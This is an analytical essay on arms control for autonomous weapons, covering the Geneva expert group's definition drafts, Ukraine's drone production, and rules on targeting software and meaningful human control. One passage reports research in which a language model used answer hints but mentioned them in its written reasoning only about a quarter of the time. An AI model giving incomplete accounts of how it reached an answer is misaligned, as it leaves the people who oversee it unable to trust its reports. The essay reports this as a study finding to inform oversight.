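The main purpose of these limits would be to keep human judgement close to the weapon. In his chapter, Scharre describes how the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to authorise a nuclear torpedo launch during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, even though the submarine's commander had ordered it. An uncrewed submarine would have nobody aboard to refuse such an order. He also worries about autonomous weapons that operate underwater for long periods without contact. If leaders agreed to end a war, they might be unable to recall these weapons for some time.

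A ban on uncrewed vehicles with nuclear warheads would have to distinguish vehicles that can patrol, wait or return from missiles that fly directly to a target. Ballistic and cruise missiles are also uncrewed, so a ban that included them would cover most of the world's nuclear forces, and the states that own those forces would not accept it.

With that distinction made, this is perhaps the most practical of the platform proposals. Few states have nuclear weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth argue that agreements are more feasible when fewer countries need to join. The vehicles would probably also be large and fairly few, though inspectors would need a way to tell whether an uncrewed submarine carried a nuclear or conventional warhead.

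The rule would not cover software that advises commanders to launch ordinary missiles, or software that orders the launch itself. Scharre and Lamberth note that an adversary probably could not see whether a state had restricted AI in its nuclear command. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) also recognises that international agreements in this area would be hard to verify, and recommends that states set their own limits.

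### Ten million drones a year

Limits on small drones would have to cover far more drones now than when researchers first proposed them. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and aims for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. The 10 million figure, about 27,000 drones a day, appears to be a forecast for the whole of 2026, as Костенко (2026) had reported in June, in *Цьогоріч Україна виготовить близько 10 млн дронів, але можемо подвоїти цю кількість*.

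Most of the drones Ukraine makes are small. РБК-Україна's late November report, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, estimates this year's output of first-person-view (FPV) drones at 8 to 9 million. A pilot flies these using a live video feed, often straight into the target. Long-range drones are a small part of the total. Ukraine was making about 300 a day in August and planned to reach 1,000 a day, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

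These figures come mainly from Ukraine, which is at war and has reasons to exaggerate, but its procurement data also show very fast growth. Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that deliveries through the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, a rise of about 270% rather than the 370% in the headline. The agency had contracted for 5.5 times as many drones. Russia and China are less open about their output, although Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones.

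At the INF Treaty's rate of about one inspection for every two missiles destroyed, verifying one year of Ukraine's drone production would require five million inspections. An inspector could count thousands of drones in one warehouse, but the count would be out of date within a day.

It would also reveal little about autonomy, because the owner can add it later. Russell (2022) warned that open-source AI and light onboard processors could turn photography drones into autonomous weapons, and that nobody could stop the code from spreading. Scharre and Lamberth add that a state can update many weapons at once far more easily than it can build more missiles.

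Evidence from the war suggests that this has begun, though the scale is unclear. *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Scharre, 2024) reports that the Ukrainian company Saker claimed in 2023 to have fielded a fully autonomous drone, the Saker Scout. Transformer's commentary *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* refers to daily battlefield casualties from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. But activists said in November 2026 that drones able to strike independently were not yet in wide use. The disagreement may be partly about whether to count drones that lock on to a target after a pilot has chosen it. There are few reliable figures on how much this guidance costs to add or how often it succeeds, so it is hard to say how quickly armies will adopt it. But a state that already has millions of suitable airframes would not have to build new ones to do so.

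Ukraine's output also weakens Russell's argument about mass production. He told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible and that mass production was the remaining barrier. Ukraine has since openly and lawfully built much of the industry this would require, in order to make piloted drones. A treaty against mass-producing autonomous weapons would still allow those factories to operate.

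### What a size limit could still achieve

Supporters of physical limits can reasonably argue that software updates do not undermine these limits. If a treaty bans all armed drones below a certain size, a drone that small is illegal whatever software it runs. Inspectors can also settle disputes by measuring the drone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that existing verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI systems have no equivalent.

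Such limits would require states to give up a great deal. A ban on armed drones smaller than two metres would probably cover most of the drones Ukraine makes, including millions of piloted ones that nobody considers autonomous. Scharre and Lamberth regard military value as the most important influence on whether states want arms control, and Ukraine and Russia seem very unlikely to accept such a ban during the war. Other armies that have watched the war may be almost as reluctant.

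Even if they agreed, unarmed drones would remain legal for farmers, photographers and military scouts. An army could keep its drones in one building and its explosives in another, and claim to have no armed drones. To prevent this, the treaty would have to limit unarmed drones too, which would burden civilians even more.

A lower size threshold might be more acceptable. Armies do not yet seem to depend on armed drones smaller than 20 centimetres, and Scharre and Lamberth note that states find it easier to renounce weapons they have not built into their forces. Russell is also most worried about drones of this size. A ban that included piloted versions would deprive armies of relatively little capability now, but perhaps much more in a few years if the weapons prove useful.

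These would also be the easiest weapons to hide. If a million really can fit in one shipping container, satellites and occasional inspections would be unlikely to find them. The ban would have to work mainly by preventing an open market. Russell pointed out on the podcast that Turkish advertisements for the Kargu have promoted its autonomous attack capabilities. A company could not advertise a banned weapon so freely, and a government that made one secretly would have to test it and train soldiers to use it without anyone reporting the programme.

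## Defining the weapon by what it does

A weapon's size doesn't reliably show whether a person or a machine chooses its targets. The Geneva expert group defined autonomous weapons by their functions. Its definition, in paragraph 25 of its September 2026 report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3), covers weapons that can find, choose and attack a target with no person operating them, whatever their size and whether or not they use AI. The group calls this a "working characterization" because states could still change it in a treaty.

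### Why functions

The approach dates from 2014, when the ICRC proposed that the talks concentrate on a weapon's "critical functions". Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the proposal was limited to these functions because modern weapons also automate navigation, flight control and fault diagnosis, most of which raises no legal or ethical concern. A definition based on autonomy in general would include every missile with an autopilot.

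France's ambassador gives two further reasons for a technology-neutral definition in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks on 31 August. Such a definition can remain valid as weapons change, and it can cover a weapon whose parts are in different places as well as one in a single casing, neither of which a list of hardware would do well.

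The group also decided against defining the weapon by its purpose. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon's session, China proposed covering only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". The Chair replied that armies often use weapons for purposes other than the original one. He gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be an excellent anti-tank gun. He added that a designer's intentions are not always clear.

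This choice also affects verification because intent is hard for outsiders to establish, as with the ban on blinding lasers. It is easier to test what a weapon can do, at least for someone with the weapon and its software, but the result holds only until the next software update.

### Three versions of the definition

The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the November 2024 wording as a provisional consensus. The group rewrote it several times over the next two years.

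| Element | November 2024 | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the parts | "integrated combination" | "functionally integrated combination" | "combination" of parts "operating together" |
| Ability | Components "enable the system to" act | "can" | "is capable of" |
| Functions | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "identify, select, and engage" | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" |
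| Deaths | Only the word "lethal" in the weapon's name | "Lethal" in the name, and a sub-paragraph on loss of life | Engagement "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| People | No human intervention | No human operator intervenes "in the execution of these tasks" | No intervention by "a human being operating the system" |

The "and/or" in the 2024 draft made the definition broader, because a weapon could qualify if people identified the target and the machine selected it, or the reverse. The later versions require the machine to be able to perform all three functions, so fewer weapons qualify.

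The May 2025 draft dropped "identify". The Chair reasoned that nobody can select a target without first identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter version because it left fewer loopholes, while others thought it blurred the line between autonomous weapons and weapons the talks don't cover. The December 2025 draft restored the word.

The group never agreed on what identification means. A text it discussed in September 2025 defined identification as scanning an area for potential targets and matching them against a stored profile, but that definition had been removed by December. Sari finds five meanings in the group's discussions, ranging from detecting that an object is present to judging that it is a lawful military target. Without an agreed meaning, a weapon's owner could try to evade the rules by arguing that the staff who wrote the target profile had already identified the targets,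 so the weapon performed only two of the three functions.

### A category or a particular target

Sub-paragraph (a) blocks that argument. In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, it consisted of one sentence, under which a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Under the September 2026 version, a weapon still counts if people have determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". That version also includes an exclusion, introduced in March 2026, for systems when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, themselves.

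Delegations worried that a "specific group" could mean almost anything. Bangladesh argued that a weapon might pick its victims from a broad category and still fall outside the definition. It preferred "a group of specific targets", meaning that a person had chosen each one. The Chair kept the original word order but put an explanation on record before delegations adopted the report. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, a specific group is one that the attackers themselves have determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If people give a system a category and it works out which objects to attack, the system still falls within the definition.

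The distinction is sensible but can be very slight in practice. Suppose scouts find an enemy tank company in a valley. A commander who orders a strike on that company has chosen a specific group, while one who orders a strike on any tanks in the valley has chosen a category. If no other tanks are there, the weapon may run the same software and hit the same vehicles in both cases, and only the written order would show whether the definition applied.

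Time also makes the distinction harder to draw. Ireland pointed out that the operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates. The tank company may drive away and ambulances take its place. The Chair therefore suggested on 31 August that the exclusion should apply only if people also determined the moment of engagement. Turkey objected that this would bring into the definition fire-and-forget missiles and loitering munitions whose targets a person had chosen. Singapore noted that nobody launching a torpedo at a moving ship can specify exactly when it will hit. The United Kingdom proposed "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "the timing of the attack". When the Chair explained the exclusion on 4 September, he referred to who had determined the group of targets but did not mention timing.

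The exclusion is also somewhat in tension with the rest of the paragraph, because it depends on what people did in a particular attack rather than on what the system can do. The Chair's reading includes a quadcopter with both piloted and autonomous modes, but a government could argue that the exclusion removes it from the definition whenever a pilot marks the target. The Chair's statement that capability governs the whole paragraph weakens this argument but probably won't stop governments from using it.

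Sub-paragraph (c) leaves the definition open to change. The December draft mentioned "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which could have allowed negotiators to exempt ships' defences, for example.

### Loss of life

The December 2025 draft did not make killing a condition. It mentioned "loss of life" only in sub-paragraph (b), which broadened the definition so that a lethal autonomous weapon still counted if its owner could also use it to wound people or destroy objects. In September 2026 the phrase also appeared in the main sentence, where it narrows the definition. An autonomous drone that could only fire nets at other drones might have met the December definition, apart from the word "lethal" in the term being defined, but it would probably not meet the September one.

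A literal reading of the new phrase would make the definition almost useless, because nobody could tell whether a weapon was covered until it had killed someone. The Chair had made the same objection to similar earlier wording. He addressed the problem by recording that the words "is capable of" also apply to the manner of engagement. A loitering munition that destroys an unattended radar is therefore covered, because it could have killed a crew.

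On that reading the phrase excludes little. Panama asked whether the definition would exclude a weapon that caused a civilian to lose a limb but not die. Almost any explosive that can take off a limb can also kill. The phrase matters more for weapons that disable people or machines without explosives. But the broad reading depends partly on a spoken explanation, and a government that wanted the definition to cover fewer weapons could rely on the text alone. In August the ICRC had called the July draft of the definition "workable and principled" and warned states not to reduce its scope. That draft did not yet include the phrase in its main sentence.

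### Weapons spread across a network

The change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" looks editorial, and the Chair said the new words meant the same thing. The United Kingdom had complained that "functionally integrated" had no accepted definition. The United States wanted the text to make clear that the system as a whole, not its individual components, identifies targets.

In EJIL: Talk!, Sari disagrees with the Chair. He reads the old wording as covering only the components that a weapon needs to work. A military weather station may send wind data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so under that reading the station was not part of the weapon. Components can operate together much more loosely, which is why the parts of a networked weapon can change between strikes. For instance, if the enemy jams a radar, a drone's camera may take over.

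Sari thinks "capable of" widens the definition further. Taken literally, the definition could cover a sensor that is able to contribute to an autonomous attack, even if it never has.

One reasonable reply is that, grammatically, the combination must be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging, so a radar alone is not an autonomous weapon. However, this does not settle which combinations count, because a modern armed force may be able to connect almost any of its sensors to almost any of its launchers.

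A coastal radar might track ships for the coastguard and also supply data to a missile battery. Under the December 2025 wording, the radar would be part of the weapon if the battery could not find targets without it. Under the September wording, it might become part of the weapon whenever its data contributed to an autonomous attack, or perhaps as soon as someone connected it to the battery.

A data centre raises the same problem. If the battery sends its images there and a model in the data centre identifies hostile ships, both wordings would seem to cover the data centre. If it only stores maps, the older wording would exclude it, but the new one might not. The same building may also house computers that process payrolls, and it would be odd to call those part of a weapon.

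The definition of a weapon has legal consequences because Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Sari suggests that they might have to review sensors and computers that are not themselves weapons, and says it is unclear whether the expert group intended this. Although reviewing everything that might someday supply data would be impractical, there is a good case for reviewing at least the software that identifies targets, because retraining one model in a data centre could change the behaviour of every launcher connected to it.

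For networked weapons, inspectors would also need a declaration that both lists the equipment and describes how the radars, computers and launchers are connected. An operator can change those connections in seconds.

### Software that recommends targets

Many armed forces use software that suggests targets to people. The first version of the definition, in August 2024, would have covered some of this software because it included systems that could "support the accomplishment of these tasks". The November 2024 draft dropped those words. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that the definition in the group's rolling text would not cover AI systems that support targeting decisions. On 31 August 2026, Australia said it did not understand the text to cover systems that only provide information to an autonomous weapon.

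The usual reason is that this software does not engage targets. Sari gives the example of Habsora, an Israeli system that reportedly compares phone records, images and location data. It may, for instance, check that a suspect's phone is at a particular address before alerting an analyst. The system makes a recommendation, and at least one person has to decide before anyone fires.

The person who intervenes may contribute very little. Sari notes that automation can reduce the operator's role to confirming what the software proposes. An analyst who approves a target after ten seconds, without opening the underlying file, has still intervened between the recommendation and the strike. The definition sets no minimum standard for the intervention, so states that want to avoid the rules on autonomous weapons could add an approval button and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Humanitarian law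 would still apply to the attack, as France stressed that it does for all systems outside the definition.

The exemption also depends on what the software is connected to. If its output goes to a launcher with no person in between, the software and the launcher together can identify, select and engage targets. The same program could go from supporting human decisions to being part of an autonomous weapon within a day.

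### Four test cases

The American Phalanx gun defends ships against missiles and aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. It can search for threats, assess and track them, fire and check the result without crew input. The crew decides in advance what kind of object counts as a threat, but choosing a category does not take the gun outside the definition. The gun also meets the condition about loss of life, because it could shoot down a piloted aircraft as well as a missile with nobody aboard. The United Kingdom argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets that meet its operator's criteria but does not truly select them. In August 2026 Czechia warned against automatically including defences that have to react within seconds. Neither objection fits the adopted text very well, so navies that want an exemption may have to negotiate one.

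Whether the definition covers a loitering munition depends on its orders. It clearly covers a Harpy launched to search an area for any radar in its library. If intelligence officers have located an air-defence battalion and the crew sends the Harpy against that battalion's six radars, the exclusion seems to apply because people identified the formation, even though the Harpy selects which of the six to hit. If that battalion leaves during the flight and another arrives, the Harpy may attack radars that nobody chose. But the Chair's capability test points towards including the Harpy on every flight, because it is always capable of the wider search.

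A piloted drone with terminal guidance falls outside the definition if its software can only lock on to a lorry that the pilot has chosen. Sari puts homing missiles in the same group. If the lorry disappears behind trees, the drone's classification may depend on a single threshold in the tracking software. A program that resumes the attack only when it recognises the same lorry is still carrying out the pilot's choice, but one that accepts any similar lorry has selected a new target, and the drone arguably meets the definition.

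A targeting database with human approval falls outside the definition if a person considers each entry and then orders a strike. The answer is less clear if the software lists fifty buildings, an officer approves the whole list in a minute and a missile battery works through it automatically. The buildings are specific targets, so the exclusion might apply. But the Chair said that the personnel must have determined a group "themselves", and it is debatable whether an officer who signs a software-generated list has done so. To find out, an investigator would need the approval logs, including how long the officer spent on each building.

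## Rules on how targeting software must behave

The definition determines which weapons the Geneva talks cover. Other clauses in the drafts concern how the software in those weapons should behave, and most would require engineering work. They call for predictable and explainable behaviour, mission settings that the weapon cannot change by itself, a new review after major modifications, realistic testing, measures against biased data and a way to stop the weapon.

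Not all of this reached the September 2026 report. According to Human Rights Watch, an advocacy organisation, the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to which several governments had objected. It also dropped references to design and development, the stages at which engineers could most easily meet such requirements. The clause on mission parameters, paragraph 36(d), and a paragraph on legal reviews were still in the text shortly before the group adopted it. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its interpretation of both that day. Human Rights Watch's list of deletions does not include the clauses on modified weapons, testing, biased data or deactivation, so some version of each probably survived.

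### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

The terms predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability all appeared in paragraph 39(c) of the July 2026 draft. Pakistan's delegate gave the clearest account of why the text needed each of them, in a debate that the United Nations transcribed in early September. Before an attack, people have to judge whether its effects will be lawful. They can do so only if they are able to anticipate how the weapon will behave (predictability), and their judgement means little unless the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). Traceability and explainability matter afterwards, when investigators try to establish what went wrong and who was responsible.

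To make a classifier predictable, an engineer would have to write down the conditions in which it works, such as daylight and open country, and the error rates a crew should expect there. To show that it is reliable, the engineer would have to run it on many examples and check that those rates hold. Software can be reliable without being predictable. A program that mistakes every yellow bus for a fuel lorry is consistent, but its crew may not know that it will do this.

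The July draft required functions to be "adequately" predictable and reliable. The Chair proposed dropping "adequately" as too ambiguous, and Turkey objected that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems. Both had a point, because an engineer cannot test software for "adequate" reliability without knowing whether that means 95% or 99.9%, and no image classifier would pass a test that allowed no errors.

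The United Kingdom explained at the United Nations meeting that traceability means being able to reconstruct an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. It does not generally mean tracing a weapon back to the person responsible for it. In practice, the manufacturer would record which data trained each version of the model, and the weapon would log its sensor images, match scores and settings. A drone that explodes on impact destroys its log, so it would have to transmit the data first, and jamming may prevent that.

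Explainability is the hardest of the four to achieve. An image classifier combines pixel values with millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "tanks have tracks". Engineers often explain a result with a heat map meant to show which pixels most affected it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested several methods of making these maps by replacing a model's learned numbers with random ones, which destroys its ability to recognise anything. Some methods still produced very similar heat maps, so their maps could not have shown what the model had learned.

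Written explanations have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave language models questions that contained hints about the answer. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an officer should be wary of treating a fluent explanation of why a building is on a target list as a record of how the software selected it.

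France argued that total explainability may not always be possible or necessary. That seems right for software that engineers have tested thoroughly in the conditions where an army will use it. Explanations would help most in unfamiliar conditions, where test results are poor predictors of how the software will behave.

### Five tanks among a thousand objects

A weapon could meet a precise accuracy requirement and still be unsafe to use where targets are rare. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. On a busy road where 5 of every 1,000 objects are tanks, it flags about 4.75 tanks and 10 other objects per 1,000, so only about 32% of the objects it flags are tanks. In an assembly area where 500 of every 1,000 objects are tanks, it flags about 475 tanks and 5 other objects, so about 99% of the objects it flags are tanks.

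The share of flagged objects that are tanks is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the proportion of objects that are tanks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the rate of false flags. The table also shows what would happen if snow reduced the detection rate to 80% and raised the rate of false flags to 3%. These figures are invented to show the effect.

| Tanks per 1,000 objects | Tanks flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are tanks | Share in snow |
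|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 99% | 96% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 9.5 | 83% | 58% |
| 5 | 4.75 | 10 | 32% | 12% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% |

If the tanks have left before the weapon arrives, everything the software flags as a tank is a mistake, even though the software meets its specification. In the assembly area, snow makes little difference to the share of flags that are correct, but on the road it cuts that share from a third to an eighth.

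Engineers can reduce false flags by setting the software to flag only closer matches, but it will then miss more tanks. If a stricter setting detected 70% of tanks and wrongly flagged one in 2,000 other objects, about 88% of the flags on the road would be correct. For 99% of flags to be correct while the software still detected 95% of tanks, it could wrongly flag only about one in 20,000 other objects. Proving that error rate with 95% confidence would require testing the software on roughly 60,000 varied images of other objects without a single error.

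A second sensor that works differently, such as a thermal camera, is more likely to catch a classifier's mistake than more frames from the same video. If the classifier mistakes a lorry carrying pipes for a tank in one frame, it will probably do so in the next fifty.

The acceptable error rate also depends on what the other objects are. Flagging a burnt-out tank wastes a munition, while flagging a bus could kill everyone aboard. Humanitarian law sets no minimum accuracy rate. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into several tasks, including assessing how reliable the information is, and argues that the duty applies to the actual object the weapon engages. A commander therefore cannot rely on the classifier's average score alone, and needs to know roughly what else is on the road. Using the same code could be acceptable in the assembly area and reckless on the road, so rules about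 software also need to cover where, when and against what an army may use it.

### Testing outside familiar conditions

The 95% and 1% in the example would come from a test and would apply only in conditions similar to that test. Barbu and colleagues (2019) tested image-recognition models on *ObjectNet*, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. The models did 40 to 45% worse on these photographs than on standard tests.

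Models have since improved considerably. *LAION-C* (Li et al., 2025) points out that models now train on huge collections of web images, which already contain the blur and compression that older tests relied on to confuse them. High scores on those tests therefore might not mean that a model can cope with something new. Six unfamiliar kinds of distortion created for the paper caused serious difficulty for recent models, including versions of Gemini and GPT-4o, but the best models still matched or beat the best human observers.

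This is good evidence against assuming that people always recognise targets better than machines. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the images were not of battlefields and a cheap drone may be unable to run the best models. An enemy also has reason to create unfamiliar conditions, using nets, smoke, decoys or logs welded to a hull. Armed forces publish very little about how well their recognition software performs, so outsiders cannot say how much its performance drops in combat.

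The drafts dealt with this problem through testing. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", and according to the ICRC, the July draft added that the environments should be variable. The Chair told delegates that the group had limited the wording to simulations so that nobody would treat a battlefield as a testing ground. Ireland replied that purely virtual simulations would not be enough. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of combat, and Ukraine said simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Kingdom saw no need for a simulation if a state could establish the weapon's performance another way.

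A simulated village contains only the objects its designers thought to include. If they left out tractors, the software could pass every test and still attack a tractor. Testers would get more convincing evidence by flying the real sensor over a range with real vehicles, in several seasons, while a separate team tried to fool it. This costs more than a simulation and still cannot cover everything. Stop Killer Robots also cautioned against relying on realistic simulations, and argued that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects unless the weapon is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

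A classifier trained on biased data can have a low overall error rate and still often misidentify one kind of object. Suppose tractors make up a tenth of the objects on the road, but the training images contained hardly any. If the classifier wrongly flags 9% of tractors and 0.1% of everything else, its overall rate of false flags is only about 1%, but nine in ten of its mistakes are tractors. Farmers would bear nearly all the risk, especially at harvest time. Under the December draft, states should take measures to prevent and mitigate such bias "as much as possible". For an engineer, that means reporting error rates separately for each kind of object and collecting more images where the rates are high.

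The United States proposed limiting the clause to bias that makes a weapon more likely to attack civilians or civilian objects. This would focus the work on the errors most relevant to humanitarian law, but engineers would still have to look for every kind of bias because they cannot know in advance which errors will endanger civilians.

### Changes during and between missions

The clause on mission parameters also covers real-time learning. The simplest way to comply is to fix the model's weights before launch and store the permitted area, duration and target types where the targeting program cannot overwrite them. Many classifiers already keep their weights fixed after training, so the part on real-time learning might require few changes.

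The weapon could still make many decisions within those settings. Turkey stated in September that the clause does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters a person has already authorised. So a drone could fly around a storm or dodge an interceptor. It is less clear whether the drone could start accepting looser matches after an hour without finding a target. The permitted target would still be "tank" and the search area would be the same, but the drone would attack objects it would have ignored at launch.

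The bigger changes happen between missions. An army could collect images from the day's flights, retrain the model overnight and send the new version to thousands of drones in the morning. Even if the new model behaved very differently, the clause would not apply once an officer pressed a button to approve the update, because a person would have intervened and nothing would have changed during a mission.

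A separate clause in the December draft covers modifications like this. Under it, states should review changes that have a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. New Zealand pointed out that a state may need to carry out the review to find out whether the impact is large enough to require one.

Suppose an update raises the classifier's detection rate from 95% to 97% but also doubles its false-flag rate to 2%. In the assembly area, the share of flags that are correct falls by about one percentage point, to 98%, and the army finds more tanks. On the road, that share falls from 32% to about 20%. An engineer who looked only at the detection rate would call the update a small improvement.

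Stop Killer Robots wanted to remove the word "significant" because it invites permissive readings. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep a threshold so that minor changes would not trigger automatic reviews. New Zealand suggested covering any modification that "may affect" the relevant functions, and the United Kingdom preferred "material", which it said weapons-review lawyers already know. A United Nations transcript records that the Chair adopted "material" throughout the text on 3 September. New Zealand's wording would probably be the most useful to an engineer, because it would require at least a quick test before anyone dismissed a change as too small to matter.

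Such a test could be largely automatic. Each new version would run on the same stored images as the old one, and a person would examine every group of objects for which the error rate had risen. The images would need to be replaced regularly, or the engineers would gradually tune the software to those images.

### Stopping the weapon

The clause on deactivation would require engineers to decide what the weapon does when it loses contact. If it aborts, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the link, but if it continues, its crew can no longer call it back. An army that values autonomy because it resists jamming will usually want the weapon to continue.

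The December draft allows a self-destruct mechanism in place of a stop command. A drone that destroys itself when its battery runs low would seem to comply, even if nobody could stop it for the first hour. If there is a stop command, the software has to check that it came from the crew, since an enemy could send a fake one. The software also has to act on the command quickly. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers its last 200 metres in about seven seconds, which leaves little time for an operator to notice a bus, press the button and wait for the signal to arrive.

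### Whether software rules are worth having

Supporters can argue that software rules address the source of targeting errors. A limit on a drone's weight would not stop its classifier from confusing tractors with tanks. A software rule would apply to the same faulty model whether it ran in a quadcopter, a ship or a data centre. A corrected version could also be sent within a day to every weapon that uses the model, whereas mines cannot be updated this way once they are laid.

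Armies also have their own reasons to follow such rules. Ukraine called predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense", because any responsible user would want them. Self-interest gives an army a strong reason to reject software that attacks its own tanks, but if its drones are cheap and plentiful, it may tolerate a classifier that is wrong two times out of three on a road full of other people's vehicles.

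Russia, India and the United Arab Emirates objected that at least some of the terms in paragraph 39(c) had no agreed meaning. States could write definitions, and Russia offered to work on them, so the objection is not decisive. Ireland and the ICRC cited the CCW's amended mine protocol as a precedent for specific technical requirements that go beyond general humanitarian law. But the protocol's limit on mines that fail to switch themselves off applies to a property of the mine that varies little from one field to the next. Compliance with a limit on mistaken attacks would depend on the surroundings as well as the software. States would therefore have to agree on test images and conditions, and manufacturers would then train their models to pass those tests.

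Secrecy would make such an agreement harder, because an enemy could learn from detailed error rates which disguises work. China wanted to delete the words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" to avoid interfering in states' domestic affairs, but a state could meet all three requirements without showing its results to anyone else.

The need for fast updates is probably the most serious practical difficulty. When an enemy changes its camouflage, soldiers may want a new model within days. A review that takes months would leave them using software with known faults, including some that endanger civilians, but a review that takes an hour might miss new faults. A sensible rule might let an army immediately withdraw a faulty version or tighten the threshold for matching a target, but require fuller testing before it loosens that threshold or adds a type of target.

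National procurement could supply some of the precision that the Geneva text lacks. A notice for a SIPRI briefing, published by UNODA (2026), describes procurement as the stage at which states carry out legal reviews and other checks and specify how people and machines will interact. A defence ministry could require by contract that a classifier wrongly flag no more than one in 20,000 civilian vehicles in named regions and seasons, and refuse to pay if it fails. The engineers would then know exactly what standard to meet, but other governments would have to take the ministry's word that the classifier met it.

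## Rules requiring human control and limits on use

Human-control rules apply to the decision to release a weapon over a particular road. A person still has to make that decision even if the manufacturer has shown that the weapon's classifier meets its specification. Outsiders could check some of the rules' limits on time, place and targets if states announced those limits in advance.

### Meaningful human control

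Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. It wanted people to control each attack. In a memorandum to diplomats that November, it argued that the people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, why a target was suggested and the weapon's likely effects. It also argued that a person should have to take a positive action to start the attack, and that those who assessed the information and launched the weapon should be accountable for the outcome.

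The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" is meant to exclude empty gestures, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on, but it doesn't define how much control is enough. As Just Security points out, people often call the phrase vague and impractical, and it leaves open who exercises control and when.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. It has two conditions, tracking and tracing. A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. It meets the tracing condition if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understood what it could do and recognised their moral responsibility for its effects.

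Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy tanks but would not want it to hit a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands. If the drone cannot recognise a surrender, it fails the tracking condition, however carefully the commander planned the mission. Now suppose only an engineer knew that the drone's classifier worked badly at night, and only the commander knew that the drone would fly at night. The tracing condition would not be met, because nobody had the understanding it requires.

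On this account, nobody has to watch the weapon at the moment of impact. An operator who approves every strike without understanding the software may still lack meaningful control. The account describes what people want from human control better than a rule about who fires the weapon does, but it is harder to check because both its conditions depend on people's reasons and understanding.

The expert group's drafts turned the idea into a list of measures. The table compares what each version asks of a commander.

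| Version | Before the attack | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Have adequate information about the target area and the weapon's effects | Start the attack by a positive action | Answer for the outcome |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018 | Understand what the system can do | Use a system that responds to the relevant reasons and facts | Accept moral responsibility for its effects |
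| Expert group draft, December 2025 | Assess the law, anticipate the effects and set limits | Keep mission settings under human authority, and be able to stop the weapon or rely on it to disable itself | Be accountable and support an investigation of any incident |
| Chair's proposal, final week of talks in 2026 | Determine from the anticipated effects that the use will be lawful | Exercise control "directly or indirectly" | Remain responsible and accountable |

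### Judgement before launch and control after it

The December draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In March 2026, the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The United States argued that existing humanitarian law does not require human control and that requiring it could unnecessarily restrict legitimate weapons. Its own policy refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment".

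In the final week of talks, the Chair changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel told the United Nations meeting that the earlier phrase, read as a single concept, suggests continuous human control of the weapon while it operates. Pakistan replied that if "human" no longer applies to "control", a reader might conclude that a machine can control itself.

Delegates also disagreed about what people must be able to do after launch. Under the Chair's proposal, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with humanitarian law. Pakistan worried that a commander could satisfy this requirement by making a prediction in good faith, even if they had no way to restrain the weapon afterwards. Norway added that the duty of constant care, which applies throughout an attack, requires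 commanders to reassess when circumstances change.

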